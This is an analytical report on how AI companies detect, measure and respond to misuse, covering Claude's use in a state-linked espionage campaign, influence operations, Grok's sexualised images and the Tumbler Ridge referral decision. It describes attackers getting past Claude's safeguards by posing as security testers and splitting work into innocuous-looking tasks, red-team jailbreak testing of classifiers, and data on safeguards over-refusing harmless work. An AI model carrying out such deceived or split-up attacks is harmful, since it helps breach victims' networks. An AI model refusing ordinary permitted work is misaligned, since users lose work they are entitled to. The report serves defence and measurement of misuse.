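In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

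The group's own staff chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in between. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The attackers mostly used freely available testing tools and wrote their own code to connect them to Claude. They still had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes reported passwords that failed or presented public information as a discovery.

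The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate. The length of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and its investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation.

Recognising this campaign required people who know how a break-in usually proceeds and can connect many separate sessions. Those are security skills, but at Anthropic the threat intelligence team that used them is part of Safeguards. OpenAI would probably have given the case to the Threat Intelligence team in its Security department. The victims' security staff might also have noticed the intrusions, without necessarily knowing that Claude was carrying them out.

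### How far skill predicts danger

A company could easily assign cases if the most dangerous hackers were also the most skilled. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the person posed, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible damage.

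Technical skill is part of the score, so the researchers removed it and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of different techniques a person used was no better a guide, at 0.27. What people asked Claude to do was more revealing. The 54 who used it to move between computers inside a victim's network scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone.

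The Chinese espionage group scored 100, even though dozens of medium-risk users had tried a similar range of techniques. The group was more dangerous because it had set Claude up to carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also designed the score themselves and included only accounts with enough recorded activity to analyse, which probably left out people Anthropic banned after one or two requests. The study is therefore better evidence about differences among hackers than about how common hackers are among all misusers.

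Hackers are also handing more of the work to AI. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic described in September 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out many steps by themselves) ran or coordinated parts of the attack, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The group linked to the Russian state used agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. But the tasks are often familiar. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the people it banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of inventing new ones.

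This favours hiring experienced security staff, since their knowledge of older attacks still applies. However, they can no longer assume that an impressive attack comes from a government.

### The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one run from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators controlled a fake research centre in Latin America and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the centre published was their own research.

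The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, compared this to the shortcuts other office workers take, but said that "in this case it helped get them caught" (NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)). OpenAI learned from the reports about activities outside ChatGPT. Its investigators still had to check the reports against news coverage, because the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

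In one report, the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet wrote about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested refusing entry to people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

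The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and to help pitch them to editors. OpenAI thought the activity resembled the work of a commercial firm hired by a client. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which few people seem to have read.

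Both groups needed good language skills, some knowledge of local politics and a sense of what editors would publish, but they didn't need to break into anything. OpenAI's investigators needed much the same skills and knowledge to understand them. Facebook's earlier method of looking for fake accounts that repeat the same material would have done little to catch articles that real editors had accepted. The OpenAI team most likely to notice the groups was Intelligence and Investigations, which employs specialists in geopolitics. Facebook's inquiry into the 2016 election suggests that a security department could also do this work if it hired similar people.

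Tips from outside also help AI companies find misuse. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. It found the Kenyan campaign after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender. Neither operation would necessarily have looked suspicious from Claude's records alone, where the Russian operator's texts resembled a local journalist's.

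### Sexualised images made with Grok

From December 29, 2025 to January 8, 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to produce and publicly post about 3 million sexualised images, according to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period and, with the help of AI, judged 65% of them to be sexualised. The group also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, but that estimate is less precise because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample.

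The group's estimate of 3 million images included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group did not examine users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who do not exist. An AI-generated summary on an OECD site, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million as non-consensual, which the sample cannot establish. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

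Making one of these images required only an account and a short request. Some users may have made hundreds, so the 3 million images may have come from far fewer than 3 million people. But these users did not have to be skilled or organised, and most probably thought of themselves as ordinary users of X.

Anyone on X could see the activity, so nobody had to uncover it. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, at first joined in by reposting generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. On January 9, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

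xAI's Safety Operations analysts, who enforce the rules on both X and Grok, were well placed to notice. Trust and safety staff elsewhere routinely estimate prevalence from random samples, as the campaign group did here, and could have measured the problem within days. They also have experience with rules on consent and with reporting child abuse material. A security team looking for intruders would have found nothing wrong, since the users were only using a feature that xAI had given them. The remedy was to change that feature, which needed somebody with authority over the product more than it needed an investigator.

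### What the companies cannot see

We can't tell from threat reports how common each kind of misuser is, because the reports contain only what a company caught and then chose to publish. Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. That selection leaves out ordinary cases, such as a person asking for a naked picture of a neighbour. The most capable attackers may also be missing because they avoid detection altogether. Nobody knows how many people in either group the reports leave out.

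Ban totals have different faults. They count accounts, and one person can open dozens. They also miss people who use somebody else's account. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity was mixed in with the customers' own.

Many offenders also use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently with other companies' models. In another case, OpenAI removed a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese authorities, and it learned about the larger operation behind the account only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials*, the reports described an operation that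 had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that also ran AI models on its own computers.

The developer of a downloadable model normally cannot see how people use it once they run it themselves. The experts Kelley and colleagues interviewed work in areas where such models matter, because people can run them with fewer built-in restrictions. A professional hacker and a teenager making sexual images of a classmate both have good reasons to prefer a model nobody monitors, so it is hard to guess whether the companies' figures understate skilled attackers or ordinary users more.

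### Staffing for numbers and for severity

How much routine work a company has depends on the number of violations. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing the appeals alone would take more than 60 full-time staff. Software can handle many of them, but people still have to write its rules, check samples of its decisions and review the doubtful cases. Trust and safety teams have more practice at this than security teams do.

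Severe cases need fewer people with rarer skills. A handful of investigators can trace an espionage campaign in ten days, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. Investigators need security experience to investigate hacking, and language skills and political knowledge to investigate influence campaigns. Axios reports that Anthropic employs hundreds of people on safety, and that its analyst jobs require the ability to think like someone evading detection. That ability is useful against the espionage group but would have done little to stop the Grok images.

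Severe misuse doesn't always take skill, and a company would be wrong to assume it does. Sexual images of children do grave harm however easily somebody made them, and a person planning violence needs no technical ability. OpenAI, for example, had banned a user who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. If security received only the cases that looked sophisticated, it would also miss some of the most dangerous hackers. A company would do better to sort cases first by the harm that could follow, and then by the knowledge needed to understand them.

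Past cases are a poor guide to staffing for mass-casualty attacks. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called biological attacks the most worrying threat. He did not expect one as soon as many people could carry it out, but he saw a serious risk of a major attack once millions of people had the means for several years. A company that hired in proportion to its bans or its published cases would employ very few biologists, and might not learn that it needed more until after an attack.

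## Do security metrics or trust and safety metrics fit AI misuse?

Neither the usual security metrics nor the usual trust and safety metrics fit AI misuse well. Trust and safety metrics work for common problems such as spam, but fail for harms as rare as attempts to make a biological weapon. Security metrics mostly describe how a company deals with attacks it has already noticed. Ban totals are worse than either, since they go up when misuse grows, when detection improves and when a company bans more people by mistake.

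### What each profession measures

Security teams care most about speed. They track the time to detect an attack and the time to contain it, which is measured from its discovery to the first action that limits the damage. They also measure their coverage of known attack methods. If their tools raise an alarm for 160 of the 200 techniques in a catalogue, coverage is 80%.

Trust and safety teams estimate the prevalence of violations and check reviewers' accuracy by having a more experienced person repeat some of their decisions. They also track the share of appealed decisions that they reverse and how long users wait for a response.

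TSPA recommends that trust and safety investigators borrow security's time-based metrics, and says that the number of actions they take is a poor guide to their success. It also suggests counting the policies and product features that a company changes after an investigation, and checking whether the same abuse comes back.

An AI developer first has to define prevalence. Stamos teaches his students to count only the bad content that got past a platform's defences. For a chatbot, that would mean counting the harmful answers it gave but not the harmful requests it refused. A better safeguard reduces this count even if people make just as many harmful requests.

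### Why most flags are wrong

When misuse is rare, even a very good classifier can flag far more innocent conversations than harmful ones. Suppose users hold 100 million conversations a day with a company's chatbot, and in 1,000 of them the user seeks serious harm. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. Each day it would flag 950 harmful conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

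The company can add a slower check, such as a larger model that rereads each flagged conversation. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Innocent conversations | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

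The second check leaves few enough flags for people to review. At five minutes each, reviewing all the classifier's flags would keep more than 1,000 people busy all day, while reviewing the 1,855 left after the second check would take about 20 people. But the company would miss 145 harmful conversations a day instead of 50. A real second check might do worse than this, because a second program is more likely to wrongly flag an innocent conversation if the first one did.

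Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that a system flags. The second check raises precision from under 1% to 46% but lowers recall from 95% to 85.5%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless here because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate, compared with 99.9% for the classifier.

### False alarms in corporate security

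In a survey of 20 security practitioners for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues had found that security staff did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, for about an hour each. The interviews suggest that the findings conflict partly because people use "false positive" to mean different things.

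The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst's remark about the alarms at a single centre, and is not an average. It does not mean that the tools were wrong 99% of the time, because most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which a tool correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool may warn about every computer running an unsafe version of Java, even though the company has chosen to keep using it. Other alarms come from badly written rules. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

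Five of the seven centres were in Britain, and the researchers reached staff through senior managers, so the interviews cannot show how common each kind of alarm is. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts from one centre between 2018 and 2022. Analysts there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of all the alerts, 49% were benign triggers, 27% were failed attacks, and only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack.

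Both studies are about defending organisations' networks, but the distinction is useful to an AI developer. When a professional penetration tester asks Claude for attack code, a classifier that flags the request has identified it correctly, but the tester has a legitimate use for the code. Checking the customer's identity would solve that problem. If a question about cleaning a bathroom sets off a chemical weapons filter, only a better filter will help. A single false positive rate counts both kinds of error together, so engineers can learn little from it about what to fix.

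Too many false alarms can also lead staff to ignore a real one. In 2013, attackers installed software on the retailer Target's network to steal customers' card details. A newly bought tool detected the software, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security centre in Minneapolis, where staff did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the staff may have distrusted the tool. Target would have scored very well on time to detect but very badly on time to contain.

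### How accurate are reviewers?

The accuracy of content moderation varies greatly with the subject. In March 2026, Meta announced that AI systems would replace the outside firms that supplied its human moderators. According to Stamos, such systems catch most terrorist and child abuse material with reasonable precision, because much of it matches known patterns. On political speech and satire, they catch most violations but also remove a lot of legitimate material. They often miss coded language and new tricks. Stamos gives no error rates, but these differences suggest that an AI developer should report accuracy separately for each type of harm.

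Checking reviewers' work has limits too. When Facebook's supervisors rechecked a random sample of decisions, they could tell whether reviewers were following the rulebook, but not whether its rules were sensible.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) found that security analysts often identified true threats correctly but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. An intruder has no right to an explanation, but a banned customer may appeal, and somebody then has to explain the ban.

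Appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans are mistakes. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, but few users appealed. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, about 0.4% of all its bans would have been mistakes. If Anthropic was wrong as often about the users who didn't appeal, the figure would be about 11%. The company could narrow this range by rechecking a random sample of all its bans.

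### Published error rates for AI safeguards

Anthropic reports that its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, caused Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a newer version refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the 0.05% as the share of all traffic that the system flagged, including any real attempts to get such help. The two descriptions give nearly the same number because almost all the traffic is harmless.

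Like the invented company, Anthropic checks conversations in two stages. A program that uses little compute analyzes Claude's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, according to the United Nations University. The system then combines the results of both checks.

At the invented company, a 0.05% flag rate would still produce 50,000 flags a day. Even if these included all 1,000 harmful conversations, only 2% of the flags would be correct. The worked example was generous in assuming that its two checks together would wrongly flag only 0.001% of innocent conversations. Customers may tolerate that many flags if each one blocks a single answer, but the company could not reasonably ban 50,000 people a day on the same evidence.

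Anthropic's figures for its most capable models are harder to compare. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, and the figure includes correct flags, so Fable 5 was not necessarily a hundred times worse than the 0.05% system. Flagged requests also usually went to a weaker model, so the customer still got an answer.

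*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still restricting dual-use subjects such as virology. The percentage covers all blocks, so it is impossible to tell from it how many had been mistakes.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks anyway so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. Many of the blocked requests in this margin are what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible computer systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model had fewer false positives on hacking than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November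 2026) describes the current version as still having strong safeguards on hacking and biology.

A count of refusals also misses some of the harm that safeguards do to ordinary work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap between their scores shows the effect of Fable's extra safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The hacking safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

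None of the hacking figures would help the retired man, because Anthropic's hacking classifiers do not cover fraud and scams unless they also involve malware or other hacking.

### Why prevalence fails for rare harms

Prevalence has an advantage over flags and appeals because a random sample can include cases nobody noticed. But the sample has to contain enough violations for a reliable estimate. If a share p of all conversations is harmful, a sample of n conversations contains about n × p harmful ones, and chance typically moves that number up or down by its square root. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, a company needs a sample in which 1.96 times that square root equals 20% of n × p. This gives n ≈ (1.96/0.2)²/p, or enough conversations to include about 96 harmful ones.

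If a violation occurs in 1 of every 100 conversations, a sample of about 9,600 conversations is enough, and one person reading a conversation a minute could finish it in four weeks. The invented company's serious cases occur in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, so the sample has to be about 9.6 million, which would take one person about 80 years to read at the same pace.

A model could read the sample much faster, but its false cases would far outnumber the real ones. If it wrongly labelled 0.1% of innocent conversations as harmful, it would report about 9,600 false cases along with the 96 real ones. The company would then believe serious misuse was about 100 times as common as it was.

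The invented company would need to sample about 192 million unflagged conversations, almost two days' traffic, to estimate equally well how much misuse its classifier misses. The sample must be that large because the classifier misses only 50 in nearly 100 million, or 1 in 2 million.

Finding no misuse in a sample is not very reassuring either. If a sample of 10,000 conversations contains no attempt to make a weapon, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, there could still be about 30,000 attempts daily.

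Prevalence also gives every violation equal weight, so a thousand spam messages count for more than one useful answer about growing a dangerous virus. Stamos advises trust and safety teams to consider a harm's severity and the product's responsibility for it, as well as its prevalence.

### What speed and coverage leave out

Time to detect has a different weakness, because it includes only the cases a company found. Suppose a team discovers ten criminal operations, each after three days, while ten others continue unnoticed for a year. The team reports an average of three days. If it then buys a better tool and finds the other ten, its average rises to 184 days, even though its detection has improved.

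Yang and colleagues found that the security centre detected most successful attacks on the day they happened, although investigating them took 53 days on average. These figures cover only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Similarly, the bioweapons filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms were off for about eleven months, and no time-to-detect figure would have included that gap until somebody noticed it.

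Coverage depends on the company's list of known methods. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocked one jailbreak in over 99% of cases. Blocking it was important because it had led the US government to impose export controls on the models, but an attacker who knows that one method no longer works will try another. Fable 5.1's classifiers later did so well on Anthropic's set of harmful hacking requests that the test could no longer distinguish a good classifier from a better one.

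Testers can look for unknown methods by attacking the system themselves. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about weapons and counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Testers found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 attempts on an older system and one in about 198,000 attempts on the newest.

The improvement could be due to chance. If the newest system were no better than the old one, testers would find about four attacks on average in that many attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The results also depend on the testers' skill. Testers in a bounty programme found no jailbreak that got an earlier two-stage version to answer all the questions fully, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

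The number of successful attacks is also a poor measure of their severity. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker model that takes over flagged requests. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates hacking jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could use them in a real attack, and how hard they are to discover. A jailbreak that helps find a famous old software flaw scores zero, because ordinary scanners can already find that flaw.

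### How teams can game these measures

Stamos shows his students a warning from the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that "the thing that you measure will get gamed." Alahmadi and colleagues describe two examples from security. Some centres judge analysts by the number of cases they close, which gives them a reason to hurry. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks are instead too cautious, and pass on doubtful alarms because they fear looking incompetent or having to pay a fine.

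An AI developer's staff could improve most of their figures without preventing any harm.

| Measure | How a team could make it look better |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | Start the clock at the first alert instead of the first harmful request |
| Time to contain | Ban one account immediately and never look for linked accounts |
| Coverage of known methods | Fill the test with easy methods |
| Prevalence | Narrow the rule so that fewer conversations break it |
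| Reviewer accuracy | Recheck mostly simple cases |
| Appeal reversals | Make appeals difficult, or reject more of them |
| Response time | Send quick automatic replies that settle nothing |
| Classifier false positive rate | Flag fewer conversations and miss more real cases |

Pairing metrics makes them harder to game. A team that lowers its false positive rate by flagging less will also lower its recall, and managers who see both numbers will notice.

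### A small set for common and catastrophic misuse

Five measures would probably work better together than the set that either security or trust and safety teams usually use. This proposal is inferred from the studies and calculations above. It is not an established standard, and no AI developer is known to use exactly this combination.

1. **Prevalence of harmful answers, for common harms only.** The company would estimate it separately for spam, scams, sexual images and so on, and recalculate older figures whenever it changed a rule.
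2. **Wrongful bans and blocks.** Reviewers would recheck a random sample without knowing the original decision, and would include cases that nobody appealed.
3. **The share of planted cases that the company catches, and how quickly.** Testers would imitate serious misuse from ordinary accounts, without warning the investigators. Because the testers know when each case began, the company could count its misses as well as its delays. A hundred cases would be enough to distinguish a system that catches 95% from one that catches 80%, although testers can plant only what they think of.
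4. **The expert effort needed to break the safeguards on catastrophic harms.** The company would record the hours and the severity of what the testers obtained, for every route to the model.
5. **Serious cases that outsiders found first.** If outside investigators report 20 operations and the company had already found 12 of them, it is probably catching about 60% of the operations that outsiders are able to see.

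Measuring prevalence and rechecking bans are ordinary trust and safety work, while planted cases and attempted break-ins are closer to penetration testing. Scientists would have to judge whether an answer about a virus was dangerous. A company that gave all misuse work to one department would therefore need to stop that department from reporting only the measures it already knew. TSPA suggests that data scientists or engineers calculate time to contain, rather than the investigators, to prevent bias. The same precaution would make sense for all five measures.

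## What should happen after misuse is found?

A company that discovers misuse should first work out who is in danger, because banning the account may not protect them. Security teams designed their response routines for intruders they can shut out, and trust and safety teams designed theirs mainly for users they can ban. Neither routine works well when the danger continues outside the company's systems. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI banned a teenager who had written to ChatGPT about gun violence. More than seven months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in Canada.

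### How the two routines differ

Security staff often use the word "incident" narrowly, to mean that a malicious person has verifiably gained access to systems and data they should not have, according to de Vesine and Randazzo in *How security incidents are different... and how they're exactly the same*. A leaked password or a newly discovered flaw doesn't count. Staff choose the word carefully because an official security incident brings in the company's lawyers and compliance staff, and possibly its board and the US financial regulator. They call lesser cases "events" and handle them with much the same process.

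Most AI misuse would not qualify as an incident. The customer who wanted a fake bank login page used their own account, and the Chinese espionage group broke into its victims' networks, not Anthropic's. Only the accounting firm's stolen password would count. But a company can choose a wider definition. NIST's includes violations of acceptable use policies, which would cover nearly all misuse.

The table compares the usual routines. The security column mostly follows de Vesine and Randazzo, who worked together at the software company Datadog and speak from personal experience. The other column combines practitioners' guidance with what platforms and AI developers do, which varies.

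| Step | Security | Trust and safety |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Confirmed malicious access | A broken rule |
| Severity | Systems and data at risk; legal duties | Harm to people, and how soon it could happen |
| Containment | Cut off access, then look for other ways in | Restrict or ban, then look for linked accounts |
| Evidence | Logs of what the intruder touched | Conversations or posts; account and payment records |
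| Notice | Regulators, and people whose protected data the intruder took | The banned user; sometimes the police or a clearing house |
| Review | A written post-incident review, often restricted by lawyers | An investigation report; changes to rules and products |
| Publication | Usually only what laws or contracts require | Totals of bans; selected cases |

Security staff are more thorough about containment. Randazzo warns that changing a stolen password is only the first step, because an intruder may have created new users or hidden a way back into the company's software. The investigation can grow quickly, and five minutes of an intruder's work can take hours to trace. If an intruder used one stolen account to open 20 applications, and one of those led to 50 servers, the team has 71 sets of data to examine.

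Security teams are careful with evidence, because wiping an infected computer before copying its contents can make it impossible to find out what happened. At an AI developer, the conversations are the evidence, and a company that quickly deletes a banned user's history to protect their privacy may destroy something the police later need. A company could preserve the records of serious cases only, and limit who can open them. This would be better than keeping everybody's conversations for years, since most of them are nobody else's business.

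Trust and safety staff are more used to harm falling on people outside the company. TSPA illustrates an investigation with an invented company that prints customers' pictures on slices of bread. A religious group complains that a stranger keeps sending it loaves covered in slurs. The company has no rule that lets it refuse the sender's orders, and the group has no way to opt out of deliveries. Like the retired man in the bank case, the group never signed up for anything, but the investigation starts with its complaint.

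Shutting out an intruder removes most of the danger to a company's systems, although it doesn't recover data already stolen. Banning a violent user protects the product, but the user can still hurt people, and the company can no longer see what they are planning.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, then 17, in June 2025. The company later said it had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that she described gun violence in conversations over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police.

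OpenAI's reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned her account but did not refer her. Its threshold for referral at the time required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to SeekYourSounds. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, defended the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, writing that, based on what OpenAI could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

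On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home and then six people at her former school, before killing herself. OpenAI was already due to meet British Columbia's government the next day. The province says the company didn't mention Van Rootselaar's account at the meeting and asked a day later for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The OpenAI staff who attended may not have known about the account, but a company with a working referral process should not have needed to ask a provincial government how to reach the police. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

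After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. OpenAI gave the account to the police.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. OpenAI's own account mentions no such dispute.

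Much of the public record still comes from OpenAI or from people suing it. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner is investigating too, and in October OpenAI went to court to challenge an order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

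In December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the release date as December 8 and reports that passages with tactical advice or weapons instructions will stay sealed. The conversations should help show whether OpenAI's reviewers made a reasonable judgement in June 2025 or missed an obvious threat.

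### What each routine would have done

A security team using the narrow definition would not have opened an incident, because Van Rootselaar used an ordinary account and did not break into any system. If the team had treated her case as a lesser event, its habit of telling outsiders only what the law requires would have made it less likely to call the police.

Two other security habits might have helped. One is to assume that an intruder will return. This might have led investigators to keep looking for a second account after the ban, although OpenAI's automated search for such accounts failed. The other is to search old records again whenever the team learns a new warning sign, in case it missed an earlier attack.

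The second habit could have been important. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria "several months ago", which means before the shooting, and that it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. But she does not mention anyone applying them to old bans. If the new criteria were in use by January, a search of the previous year's bans for violence would probably have turned up Van Rootselaar's account before the shooting. The idea is familiar in trust and safety too, since TSPA similarly advises checking whether the same abuse comes back.

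OpenAI's response closely resembled the trust and safety routine. A classifier found the account, people reviewed it, and the company enforced its rule and considered a referral. A platform would probably have done much the same. Facebook's old test for threats, which depended on details such as a time and a place, could easily have missed a teenager who described shootings for days without naming a school or a date.

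OpenAI has since moved away from that kind of checklist. Its reviewers can now refer a user who may pose a risk of imminent violence, even if the user never discusses the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised the Canadian government that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users, and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems. ChatGPT is to direct people in distress to local support.

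The new criteria are harder to apply consistently. Two reviewers who agree on whether a message names a place may still disagree on whether its author seems dangerous. OpenAI will need to check how often its reviewers decide the same conversation differently, as Facebook did with its moderators.

### When to call the police

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This is possible but far from certain. US prosecutors allege that Van Rootselaar discussed the attack with an American man from November 2025, months after OpenAI banned her. If officers had visited her in June, they might have found no plan.

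However, the police knew things about her that OpenAI did not. They had been to her home several times over her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the police returned the guns about a month before the shooting. If so, a referral from OpenAI could have been on file when they decided to return them.

The main argument for referring more people to the police is that a company sees only part of a person's life. A conversation that a company reviewer reads as dark fantasy may alarm an officer who has been to the person's home.

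The argument against referring users to the police is that nearly all of those a company could refer will never attack anybody. Suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and 20 belong to future attackers. If it reports them all, the police receive 5,000 reports for each attacker. A stricter rule might produce 1,000 reports that include five of the attackers, or 200 for each. The police could handle that far more easily, but 15 attackers would go unreported. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

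Police records could improve the odds. Suppose officers had previously taken weapons from half of the 20 attackers and from 1% of the other people. Checking all 100,000 names against those records would narrow the list to ten attackers and about 1,000 harmless people, or roughly one attacker per 100 people. But to run that check, the company would have to tell the police about the private thoughts of 100,000 people.

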